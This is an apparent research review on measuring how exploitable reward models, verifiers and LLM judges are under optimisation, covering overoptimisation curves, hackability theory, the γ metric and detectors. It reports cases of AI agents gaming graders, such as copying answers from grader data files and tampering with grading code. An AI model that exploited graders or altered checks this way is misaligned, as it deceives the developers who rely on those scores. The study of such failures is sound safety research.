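# Measuring how exploitable reward graders are under optimisation pressure

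## What makes a grader exploitable

Developers train and select AI systems largely on automatic scores, because people cannot read every output a model produces during training. These scores determine which behaviour the training strengthens. A *grader* is anything that gives such scores, such as a program or another model, and the *policy* is the model whose outputs it scores. Every grader makes mistakes, and an optimiser that searches for high scores tends to find the mistakes that raise them. A grader is exploitable to the extent that this search ends in bad outputs that score well.

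One common grader is the *reward model*, a neural network trained on human comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to give each answer a number that predicts their choice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as lossy compression, because it reduces many context-dependent judgements to a single number that still reflects traits that merely accompanied good answers, such as length or an authoritative tone. A *language-model judge* is a general model that reads an answer and returns a verdict. Where a task has a right answer, developers can use a *verifier*, which decides whether an output is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes three kinds: answer checkers compare a final answer with a reference, execution-based checkers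 run a program against unit tests, and model-based verifiers use a language model to make the comparison. All of them fail on some inputs. One answer checker in the survey accepts results that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more, and some language-model judges approve a response consisting of a single colon.

A grader can reject a correct output (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Policies exploit false positives, but the number of false positives is a poor guide to the damage. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the policy still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the trigger "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The tasks differ, so the figures are not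 directly comparable, but the results contrast because a policy can easily learn to write a trigger word and cannot learn to cause a random error.

Experimenters therefore distinguish two scores. The *proxy reward* is the score the grader gives, which the optimiser has access to. The *gold reward* is the experiment's reference measure of true quality, which is hidden from the optimiser. It may come from people, a stricter checker or a larger model, and it has errors of its own. (Mathematical work can define the *true reward* directly.) An *exploit* is an output that the grader rewards although it is wrong or bad according to the gold reward. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which further optimisation of the proxy lowers the gold reward.

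### Two ways to push on a grader

The simplest optimiser is *best-of-n*. The policy produces n outputs for a prompt, the grader scores them, and the procedure keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change, but the distribution of selected outputs shifts further towards outputs the grader scores highly as n grows.

In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the policy answers each prompt several times. Each answer receives an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a verifier accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of roughly 2.5 and the other seven get about −0.4. The next update then makes the accepted answer more likely and the others less likely. The advantage is calculated only from the verifier's rewards, whether or not they are correct, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier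 accepts, including false positives, as Gupta and Joshi note.

Researchers often compare such different optimisers by how far each has moved the policy from its starting point. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A value of zero means no change, and the value is 0.69, the logarithm of 2, if every output that the new policy produces has become twice as likely. Many training set-ups subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to penalise drift.

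For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.93 for n = 1024. Each sixteenfold increase in samples adds less than three nats, which is why researchers regard best-of-n as a gentle optimiser when they measure it this way. Researchers long treated the formula as an equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a policy has two equally likely outputs and the grader scores one higher. The worse output is selected only if all n samples produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the selected distribution approaches certainty on the better one as n grows. Its divergence from the original policy can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

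The formula is nearly exact when repeated samples are rare. If no single output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Long texts usually meet that condition, but short answers, such as a number or a yes or no, often do not. In those cases, the formula can greatly overstate how far an optimiser has moved.

### Why almost every proxy fails a yes-or-no test

In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Take two reward functions and a set of policies, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward that policy π earns under each. The two rewards are *hackable* on that set if it contains policies π and π′ with

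J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values the first plan at 1 and the second at 2, so the proxy and the owner's values form a hackable pair. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no plan that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner, and the pair is unhackable.

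The second proxy is safe only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. For example, a robot that cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and one that always cleans the kitchen scores 0, but they are worth 0.5 and 1 to the owner.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. A pair of rewards is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if one of them is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy in the set the same value, or if the two are *equivalent*, meaning they put all the policies in the same order. If the set of policies contains an open set, no other pairs are unhackable. Roughly, a set is open if slightly changing the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any direction, gives another policy in the set.

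A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum, in which each reward counts in proportion to how often the policy collects it. For any reward function, the plot of expected reward against those frequencies is therefore a tilted plane. If the planes for two reward functions tilt in the same direction, both functions rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, there is a direction in which one plane rises while the other falls, and a set of policies with thickness always has room for a small step in that direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem as a special case of a broader result about such opposing slopes.

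The theorem still applies if one considers only policies that score close to the best possible, or only policies that act almost deterministically, because both sets contain an open set of policies. For finite policy sets, Skalse and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original statement omitted. Neural networks fall between these cases because their parameters vary continuously but may not reach every combination of probabilities. The theory for such sets is incomplete, and it would be rash to assume that they escape the problem.

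Nearly every useful proxy is hackable under the definition from Skalse and colleagues, so the definition cannot be used to distinguish good graders from poor ones. They themselves call it "arguably too strict". It counts a hackable pair of policies even if no optimiser would ever find them, and it treats a tiny loss of true reward the same as a ruinous one. They suggest measuring hackability in proportion to the probability of encountering such policies. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also objects that a hackable pair doesn't show whether the final policy does good or harm.

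*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, taken from Laidlaw and colleagues, that is based on the outcome instead. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy did. This is closer to what developers worry about, but it still gives a yes-or-no answer, and it concerns the end point of unlimited optimisation, which real training seldom reaches. Developers want to know how much harm a given amount of search causes.

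### Five outputs and two proxies

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a small example to show what a measure of exploitability has to capture. The example has two faulty graders and a policy with only five possible outputs, so every quantity has an exact value.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
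| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without selection, the policy's average true reward is 0.3085. Proxy A scores the three common outputs almost correctly but is far off on the two rare ones. Proxy B scores every output almost correctly except a, which is both the worst and the most common.

Best-of-n has an exact solution here. Put the outputs in order of proxy score, and let F be the probability that one sample scores no higher than a given output. All n samples do so with probability Fⁿ, and subtracting the same figure for the next output down gives the chance that the given output wins. Take output c under proxy A with n = 4. A sample lands on a, b or c with probability 0.96, and on a or b with probability 0.8, so c wins with probability 0.96⁴ − 0.8⁴, or 0.44. Repeating the calculation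 for all outputs and several values of n gives these averages:

| n | Proxy A score | True reward under A | Proxy B score | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.751 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.624 | 0.892 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 0.900 | 0.003 |
| 64 | 0.933 | 0.354 | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| 1024 | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

Under proxy A, selection at first more than doubles the true reward, because a small search mostly finds b and c. The true reward peaks at 0.680 when n = 8. With larger n, the search finds d and then e often enough that the grader's errors lower the true reward towards 0.100, the value of e. Under proxy B, the true reward falls from the first extra sample.

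Yet the two graders have the same largest error, since proxy A overrates e by 0.9 and proxy B overrates a by 0.9. Ranking them by that error would give a tie, although with eight samples one is useful and the other destroys almost all the value. Wahi notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant can be wrong by any amount and still do no harm under selection, because it puts all outputs in the right order.

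Distance from the starting policy does not rank the two proxies either. Output a begins with half the probability, so selection under proxy B can never move the policy by more than 0.69 nats. Under proxy A, the policy peaks after moving 1.1 nats. Proxy B therefore does nearly all its damage at distances where selection under proxy A is still improving the policy.

A test on ordinary outputs would not settle the matter either. On the starting policy's samples, proxy B correlates with the true reward at −0.43, so any such test would catch it. Proxy A correlates at 0.93 and would easily pass most checks, because its faults are confined to two outputs that together make up 4% of samples. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, proxy A is hackable, while proxy B fails the entry condition.

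Five outputs cannot show how often real graders behave in these ways, and Wahi does not claim that they can. But the shapes of the two curves are general. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, true reward either moves in one direction throughout as selection grows stronger or changes direction exactly once. It calls the point where true reward stops rising and starts to fall the "hacking threshold".

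*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports robot control experiments in which a planner generates many candidate plans and follows the one that a scorer rates highest. With scorers learned from preferences, harder search lowered the true return on every task but one. With a perfect scorer, harder search kept or improved the true return on every task except one with a hopping robot. That exception means that a fall in true return under search is not always caused by the grader. Without the perfect scorer for comparison, every fall would have been attributed to the learned scorers.

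### A weak grader and a model inclined to cheat

How often exploits occur depends on the policy as well as the grader. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on the same multi-step tool-use tasks, which contained shortcuts. In one run, a model that had to filter a large log file found the answers in a file of grader data and copied them. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The graders were identical, so this spread reflects differences between the models. Thaman then hardened the environment, for instance by removing access to files that the task did not need, which cut exploit rates by 87.7% in relative terms. An exploit rate on its own combines the effects of the model and the environment, so it is little use for judging a grader unless the policy stays fixed.

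Agents can also attempt exploits that the grader is not vulnerable to. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, tested fourteen models, including recent frontier models, and its reviewers found an attempted exploit in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). Some agents tampered with the grading machinery, but this never raised a score because the grader uses its own clean copy of the source and the checking code.

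*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) shows the opposite case. It studies rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge applies to an answer, and most of its exploits come from an attacker told to ignore honesty. One experiment replaced the attacker with an ordinary policy that never saw the rubric. The policy wrote five answers for each of 18 tasks, and the judge used the rubric to pick the best. The chosen answer was dishonest in 27.8% of cases, against 44.4% for a random pick. All of the dishonest choices came from the five tasks where none of the answers was honest, so the judge picked an honest answer on the other 13. Eighteen tasks is a small sample, and picking the best of five answers applies little optimisation pressure. Still, a rubric that a determined attacker can defeat may be useful for choosing among answers from a policy that is not trying to defeat it.

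### Four views of what to measure

Researchers have responded to these complications with four broad kinds of measure. The most direct is to optimise against the grader and track the gold reward, often by fitting a curve to its rise and fall. Another, which takes fewer resources, is to measure how often the grader errs on a fixed set of answers with known labels.

A third view is that the search for a grader's worst errors should happen before any training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this for verifiers by generating test cases and looking for "silent false positives", which are wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. It notes that finding none shows only that there were none among the generated cases.

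The fourth view starts from the policy, because a flaw in the grader cannot earn a reward if the policy never produces an error that exploits it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines *exposure* as how often the starting policy produces an error pattern multiplied by how often the grader accepts it.

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) make a similar division for robots. Their survey of roughly 150 verifiers names three kinds of metric: agreement with a fixed reference, the quality of the policy trained on the verifier, and the verifier's behaviour on candidates built to score highly without succeeding. These match the fixed test, the training run and the search for errors, but the survey has no separate category for exposure. Wan and colleagues explain that good average accuracy is enough when a verifier filters existing recordings or ranks finished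 policies, because those candidates weren't produced to raise its score. When a verifier supplies a training reward, however, training acts as a search for its mistakes, and one rare region of wrong scores can make it useless. They report that the field still has no shared benchmark for how well learned robot verifiers withstand this search.

Many authors combine these views, which are less opposed than this list may suggest. Lyu and colleagues, for example, test each judge on a fixed set of 471 problems, sample the starting policy to see which error patterns it produces, and then train with GRPO to see which flaw the policy exploits first.

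## Measuring the fall in true quality under optimisation

Optimising against a grader while tracking the gold reward measures the fall in quality directly, whereas every other measure only forecasts it. A false positive matters only if training turns it into worse outputs, and a training run shows whether that happens without anyone having to guess which errors the optimiser will find. The result also reflects how much each error matters, which comparing the largest errors of proxies A and B could not show.

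The practical obstacle is measuring the gold reward. Tracing a curve requires quality estimates at many levels of optimisation, each averaged over many prompts, and that many human judgements would be too expensive for most experiments.

### A gold model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary user instructions. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Each proxy learned from the gold model as an ordinary reward model learns from human annotators, except that the experimenters could consult the gold model as often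 as they liked.

They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy. With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

The smooth rise and fall in gold score appears only in averages over many prompts. For example, one prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples it chose an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and with 30,000 it chose one about a pothole, which scored 0.55.

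### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues describe the averages with two short formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Then

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and can differ from proxy to proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for the very start of training.

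The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. The score falls back to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, and the whole gain is gone at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million.

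For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). The curve peaks there, at a height of β exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times the distance at the peak.

A curve with two free constants can fit many datasets, so the best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted new data. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. They found no comparably good formula for the proxy score.

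Gao and colleagues also explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, the gold score rises on average by half of any increase in the proxy score. More noise makes this fraction smaller but never negative, so noise of this kind can reduce the benefit of optimisation but can't make the outputs worse. They therefore attribute the fall, and most of β, to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

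Larger proxies had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted all the proxies, so their size mattered only through β. In the best-of-n formula, halving β while α stays the same doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training a proxy on four times as many different comparisons helped, but training it four times on the same comparisons did not. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which relates the achievable gain to the number of comparisons and the KL divergence.

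Two further results bear on how developers train. A penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so it worked only as a way of stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons looks more promising. Suppose a run covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new proxy, and that α and β stay the same. Each stage then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the stages together give

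R(d) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Gao and colleagues derived this from the fitted curve but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

### The same rise and fall in later methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, making preferred answers more likely than rejected ones relative to the starting policy. The logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one serves as an implicit reward. Although these methods have no separate grader to exploit, this may not prevent overoptimisation.

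Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that true quality also falls when direct alignment algorithms optimise too far. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three of these algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 supplied the gold reward by comparing each model's summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the model's win rate rose and then fell. Runs with loose constraints often did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

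The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as their curve, so the data support a rise and then a fall in true quality but don't determine the exact form.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that the comparisons don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the dataset contains two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. The training objective depends only on the relative probability of those two answers. A policy that gives each of them half the probability satisfies it, but so does a policy that puts all the probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny part of the possible answers, so a policy has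 a lot of room to drift towards unjudged ones.

The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. Gao and colleagues had compared two policy sizes and found that size made almost no difference to overoptimisation. The results probably differ because in DPO the policy and the implicit grader are the same network, so a larger policy also means a larger grader. Within each model size, neither implicit reward accuracy nor training loss tracked summary quality. Only the comparison with a gold reference revealed the decline, which is a strong reason to measure it directly.

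Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern in *Rubric Dropout*, using GRPO and a language-model judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, checking each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate benchmark. On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The decline was not visible in the reward on the training questions, which still averaged 98.0% for medicine and 94.8% for science late in training.

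Yang and colleagues argue that if the stronger judge were simply harsher by a constant amount, its whole curve would be lower, but it wouldn't fall while the other curve rises. They concede that this doesn't rule out a gold judge whose errors change as the policy changes.

They then used the measurement to test a remedy that leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. With about half of the criteria left out, the peak on the science benchmark rose only slightly, from 67.5% to 69.8%, but the average over the last 200 steps rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. A curve can therefore distinguish how good the outputs become from how much of that quality remains after further training.

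### Reducing the curve to one number

To compare many graders, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, condense the curves into a single number, the degree of overoptimisation γ. They fit the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues and compute

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

where x is the square root of the KL divergence, f is the gold curve and g is the proxy curve. The numerator is the area between the two curves and the denominator is the area under the gold curve. If the curves coincide, γ is 0.

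If the gold curve is x(1 − 0.4x) and the proxy curve is x(1 − 0.1x), the gap between them is 0.3x². From x = 0 to x = 2, the area of the gap is 0.1 × 2³ = 0.8, and the area under the gold curve is 2²/2 − 0.4 × 2³/3 ≈ 0.93. Dividing the first area by the second gives γ ≈ 0.86.

The upper limit k has to be in the same unit as x. Kim and colleagues describe k as the largest KL divergence, but x is the square root of the KL divergence. In the example, the largest divergence is 4 nats, so the correct limit is 2. Integrating to 4 would include values of the gold curve far below zero and give a γ of −12.

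Kim and colleagues describe the proxy curve as the gold reward of the answer that the proxy picks, whereas in the work of Gao and colleagues it would be the proxy's own score. Kim and colleagues' results fit their description, since their weakest reward model has a γ of 0.99, as expected from a grader whose picks are hardly better than random. On this reading, f is the gold reward when the gold grader picks the answer, g is the gold reward when the proxy picks it, and γ is roughly the share of the possible improvement that the proxy misses. (In the example, x(1 − 0.1x) would then be the gold curve and γ would be 0.46.) A grader that picked at random would score about 1 even if no policy had exploited anything. So γ measures how poorly a grader selects, and a fall in gold reward is only one of the things that can raise it.

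Kim and colleagues calculated γ for 14 publicly available reward models. Nine of them score whole answers, and five are process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Each of two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, generated n = 1024 answers to each of 500 high-school mathematics problems. The gold reward was either the score from the strongest of the 14 models or whether the answer was correct.

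They then compared γ with how well each reward model worked in use. They report strong links with the accuracy of best-of-64 on the same problems and on 390 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. For policies trained with PPO, r² exceeded 0.7. (r² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with another accounts for.)

For the Mistral policy, the published values of γ (with correctness as the gold reward) and best-of-64 accuracy on the same 500 problems lie almost on a straight line (r² of about 0.99). This is less impressive than it looks, because both numbers come from letting the same grader pick among samples for the same problems, so a strong correlation was almost guaranteed. The exam problems are a better test because they are new.

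PPO is the most independent check, but it was run with only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other. Accuracy after PPO training ranged from 26.0% to 30.2% for the Mistral policy and from 25.2% to 29.4% for the Llama policy. A single score near 28% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two percentage points, so much of that spread could be noise. In these runs, the choice of grader mattered far more for best-of-64 selection than for training, with best-of-64 accuracy ranging from 26.2% to 56.2% for the Mistral policy.

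### Sixteen cheaper tests

Half a million scores per grader is too many for routine use, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheap test that predicts γ. They built 16 test designs from correct and wrong answers to the same 500 problems. The designs differ in who wrote the answers, how many there are, and how the grader earns a point. In the strict version it earns one only if every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The lenient version averages over all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Across both policies and both gold rewards, r² with γ ran from 0.01 to 0.94. These eight designs, with the Mistral policy and correctness as the gold reward, show most of the range:

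| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | One from GPT-4 without preference training | One pair | 0.03 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 without preference training | One pair | 0.18 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | One pair | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o answer in three styles | GPT-4o answer in three styles | Lenient | 0.41 |
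| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | Lenient | 0.85 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | Strict | 0.94 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Lenient | 0.89 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Strict | 0.94 |

The design in the top row is the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and scores on it predict almost nothing about γ. Its correct solutions were written by humans and are short, averaging 219 tokens, while its wrong answers are long, so a grader can do well by scoring short answers higher. One reward model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 95.1% on this design, but only 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions to an average of 407 tokens. It also had the worst γ of all 14 models.

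Answers from many models gave better tests of a grader than one answer rephrased in several styles, because optimisation exposes a grader to many kinds of mistake and rephrasing mostly changes the wording.

However, the designs closest to γ were not the best predictors of training results. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with accuracy after PPO, while another had an r² of more than 0.83 with that accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the optimisers. In best-of-n, a single overrated wrong answer can win, so the grader has to score the right answer above every wrong one. Strict scoring checks for this. γ also comes from best-of-n, so a test tuned to match γ is tuned to best-of-n. PPO learns from the scores of all the answers it samples, so a grader that orders most pairs correctly can still give the policy a useful training signal.

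Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and advise using γ to check a benchmark but not designing the benchmark to optimise it. That advice seems sensible, but with at most ten reward models the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance. In a smaller follow-up with nine reward models and best-of-16, lenient scoring of varied answers predicted results on programming tasks better than two existing benchmarks did. On safety tasks it ranked the reward models better than those benchmarks, but its r² was not significant.

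### What the curve depends on

Cost limits this approach even without human judges. Best-of-n needs relatively little compute because every grader can score the same stored answers, but reinforcement learning needs a new training run for each grader. Kim and colleagues lacked the resources to run PPO with all of their graders. The gold reward adds to the cost. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they used it only for periodic checks.

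The result also depends on the policy. In tests by Kim and colleagues, best-of-64 with the Mistral policy solved 37.8% of the problems using the reward model ArmoRM and 35.6% using the reward model Eurus. With the Llama policy, Eurus did better, at 38.4% compared with 32.8% for ArmoRM. Somewhat reassuringly, Gao and colleagues found that their 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, but they tested only those two sizes, and both policies came from the same model family.

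γ also depends on the range of x tested. In the worked example, the same grader has a γ of 0.27 if x stops at 1, 0.86 if it stops at 2, and 1.39 if it continues to 2.44, which corresponds to n = 1024. Values of γ are therefore comparable only between graders tested over the same range, and a run that stops before the peak shows no fall. If Yang and colleagues had stopped their medical run at step 240, they would have seen both scores rising.

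Developers also cannot assume that a small KL divergence is safe. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal questions in which accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats, though training software often logs an average per token, so the divergence over whole answers may have been larger. The accuracy figures are rough with only 84 examples, but the final comparison, on 320 examples, leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. Training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones.

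The gold score need not rise and then fall. The best-of-n formula can also produce the other shapes that theory allows, if α and β are allowed to be negative. For example, with a positive α and a negative β, the gold score keeps rising. Anyone fitting the formula should therefore estimate the signs from the data.

An average can also hide a particular kind of failure. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on rewards from models that judge images, and measured the outcome from the simulator's state. Overall task success rose while one kind of failure became more common. A test that checks only for a fall in average gold reward would miss this, so experimenters need to track the failures they care about separately.

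All of these measurements need a gold reward, and the source of that reward has errors too. In the riddle from Gao and colleagues, the gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer. Their set-up measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want, which they call its main limitation.

### Looking for exploitation without a gold reward

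Developers could detect exploitation during training without an expensive reference if it left visible traces in the grader's behaviour. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) bases its Evaluator Stress Test on this idea. A good answer should keep its score when only its layout changes. If the score collapses when bullet points are removed, the policy was probably using them to earn that score.

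For each output, the test creates five versions with a different format, for example with headings removed or bullet points turned into paragraphs, and five with the same format but reworded or condensed content. Automatic checks discard versions whose meaning has drifted too far. The test then calculates how much the judge's score drops on average when the format changes (Δ_format) and when the content changes (Δ_content), and combines the two:

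G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A drop of 0.3 for format and 0.1 for content gives G = 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the test flags the output. Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but this fails when rewording raises the score. In their example of exploitation, the two drops are 0.31 and −0.12, so G is about 1.6.

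The complete system adds two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human preferences, and the other looks for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 human-labelled pairs of responses from four tasks. They report a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged cases that were real exploitation) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of real cases that the system flagged). Those figures match their result for summaries graded by GPT-4, but their more detailed tables give 71.7% and 75.2% for all the data. At these overall rates, the system would catch about 154 of the roughly 205 cases of exploitation (17% of the total) and raise about 60 false alarms. The alarm typically came three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

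The format test alone catches a narrower class of exploits. It found 76.4% of those that depend on format, but only 14.2% of confident fabrications, 11.7% of answers that flatter the user's opinion, and 18.3% of invented citations. Changing the format doesn't remove false claims, so a judge that scores them as true keeps rewarding them. The correlation detector found between 67% and 71% of these last three types, but it needs human preferences to compare with the judge's scores.

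Akter and colleagues tested a system of six detectors on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from simulated games and control tasks, and report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. Removing either of the two detectors that compare the proxy reward with the true reward hurt performance far more than removing any of the other four.

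## Testing graders on fixed sets of answers

Researchers can compare graders by collecting answers of known quality once and counting how often each grader prefers the better ones. This takes much less computation than optimising against each grader. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its test of this kind takes about eight minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and half an hour for one with 70 billion. Every grader scores the same answers, so the results are comparable between graders and anyone can repeat the test.

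Supporters of such benchmarks claim only that a well-designed fixed test predicts the outcome of optimisation well enough to choose a grader, not that it reproduces optimisation. Sometimes the prediction is good enough. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers of mathematics and engineering answers, compared verifiers' accuracy with the performance of policies trained on their verdicts, and found an r² of 0.94 for policies with 8 billion parameters and 0.92 for those with 14 billion.

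### How a benchmark works

Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and one or more rejected answers. A grader's accuracy is the share of items on which it scores the chosen answer above all the rejected ones. With one rejected answer, random guessing gives 50% accuracy. RewardBench 2 uses three rejected answers, which lowers this to 25% and leaves a wider range of scores for telling good graders apart.

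RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six area scores. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Many earlier benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers later give to the trained policy, so a correlation between a grader's benchmark score and the policy's test scores may partly reflect the shared prompts.

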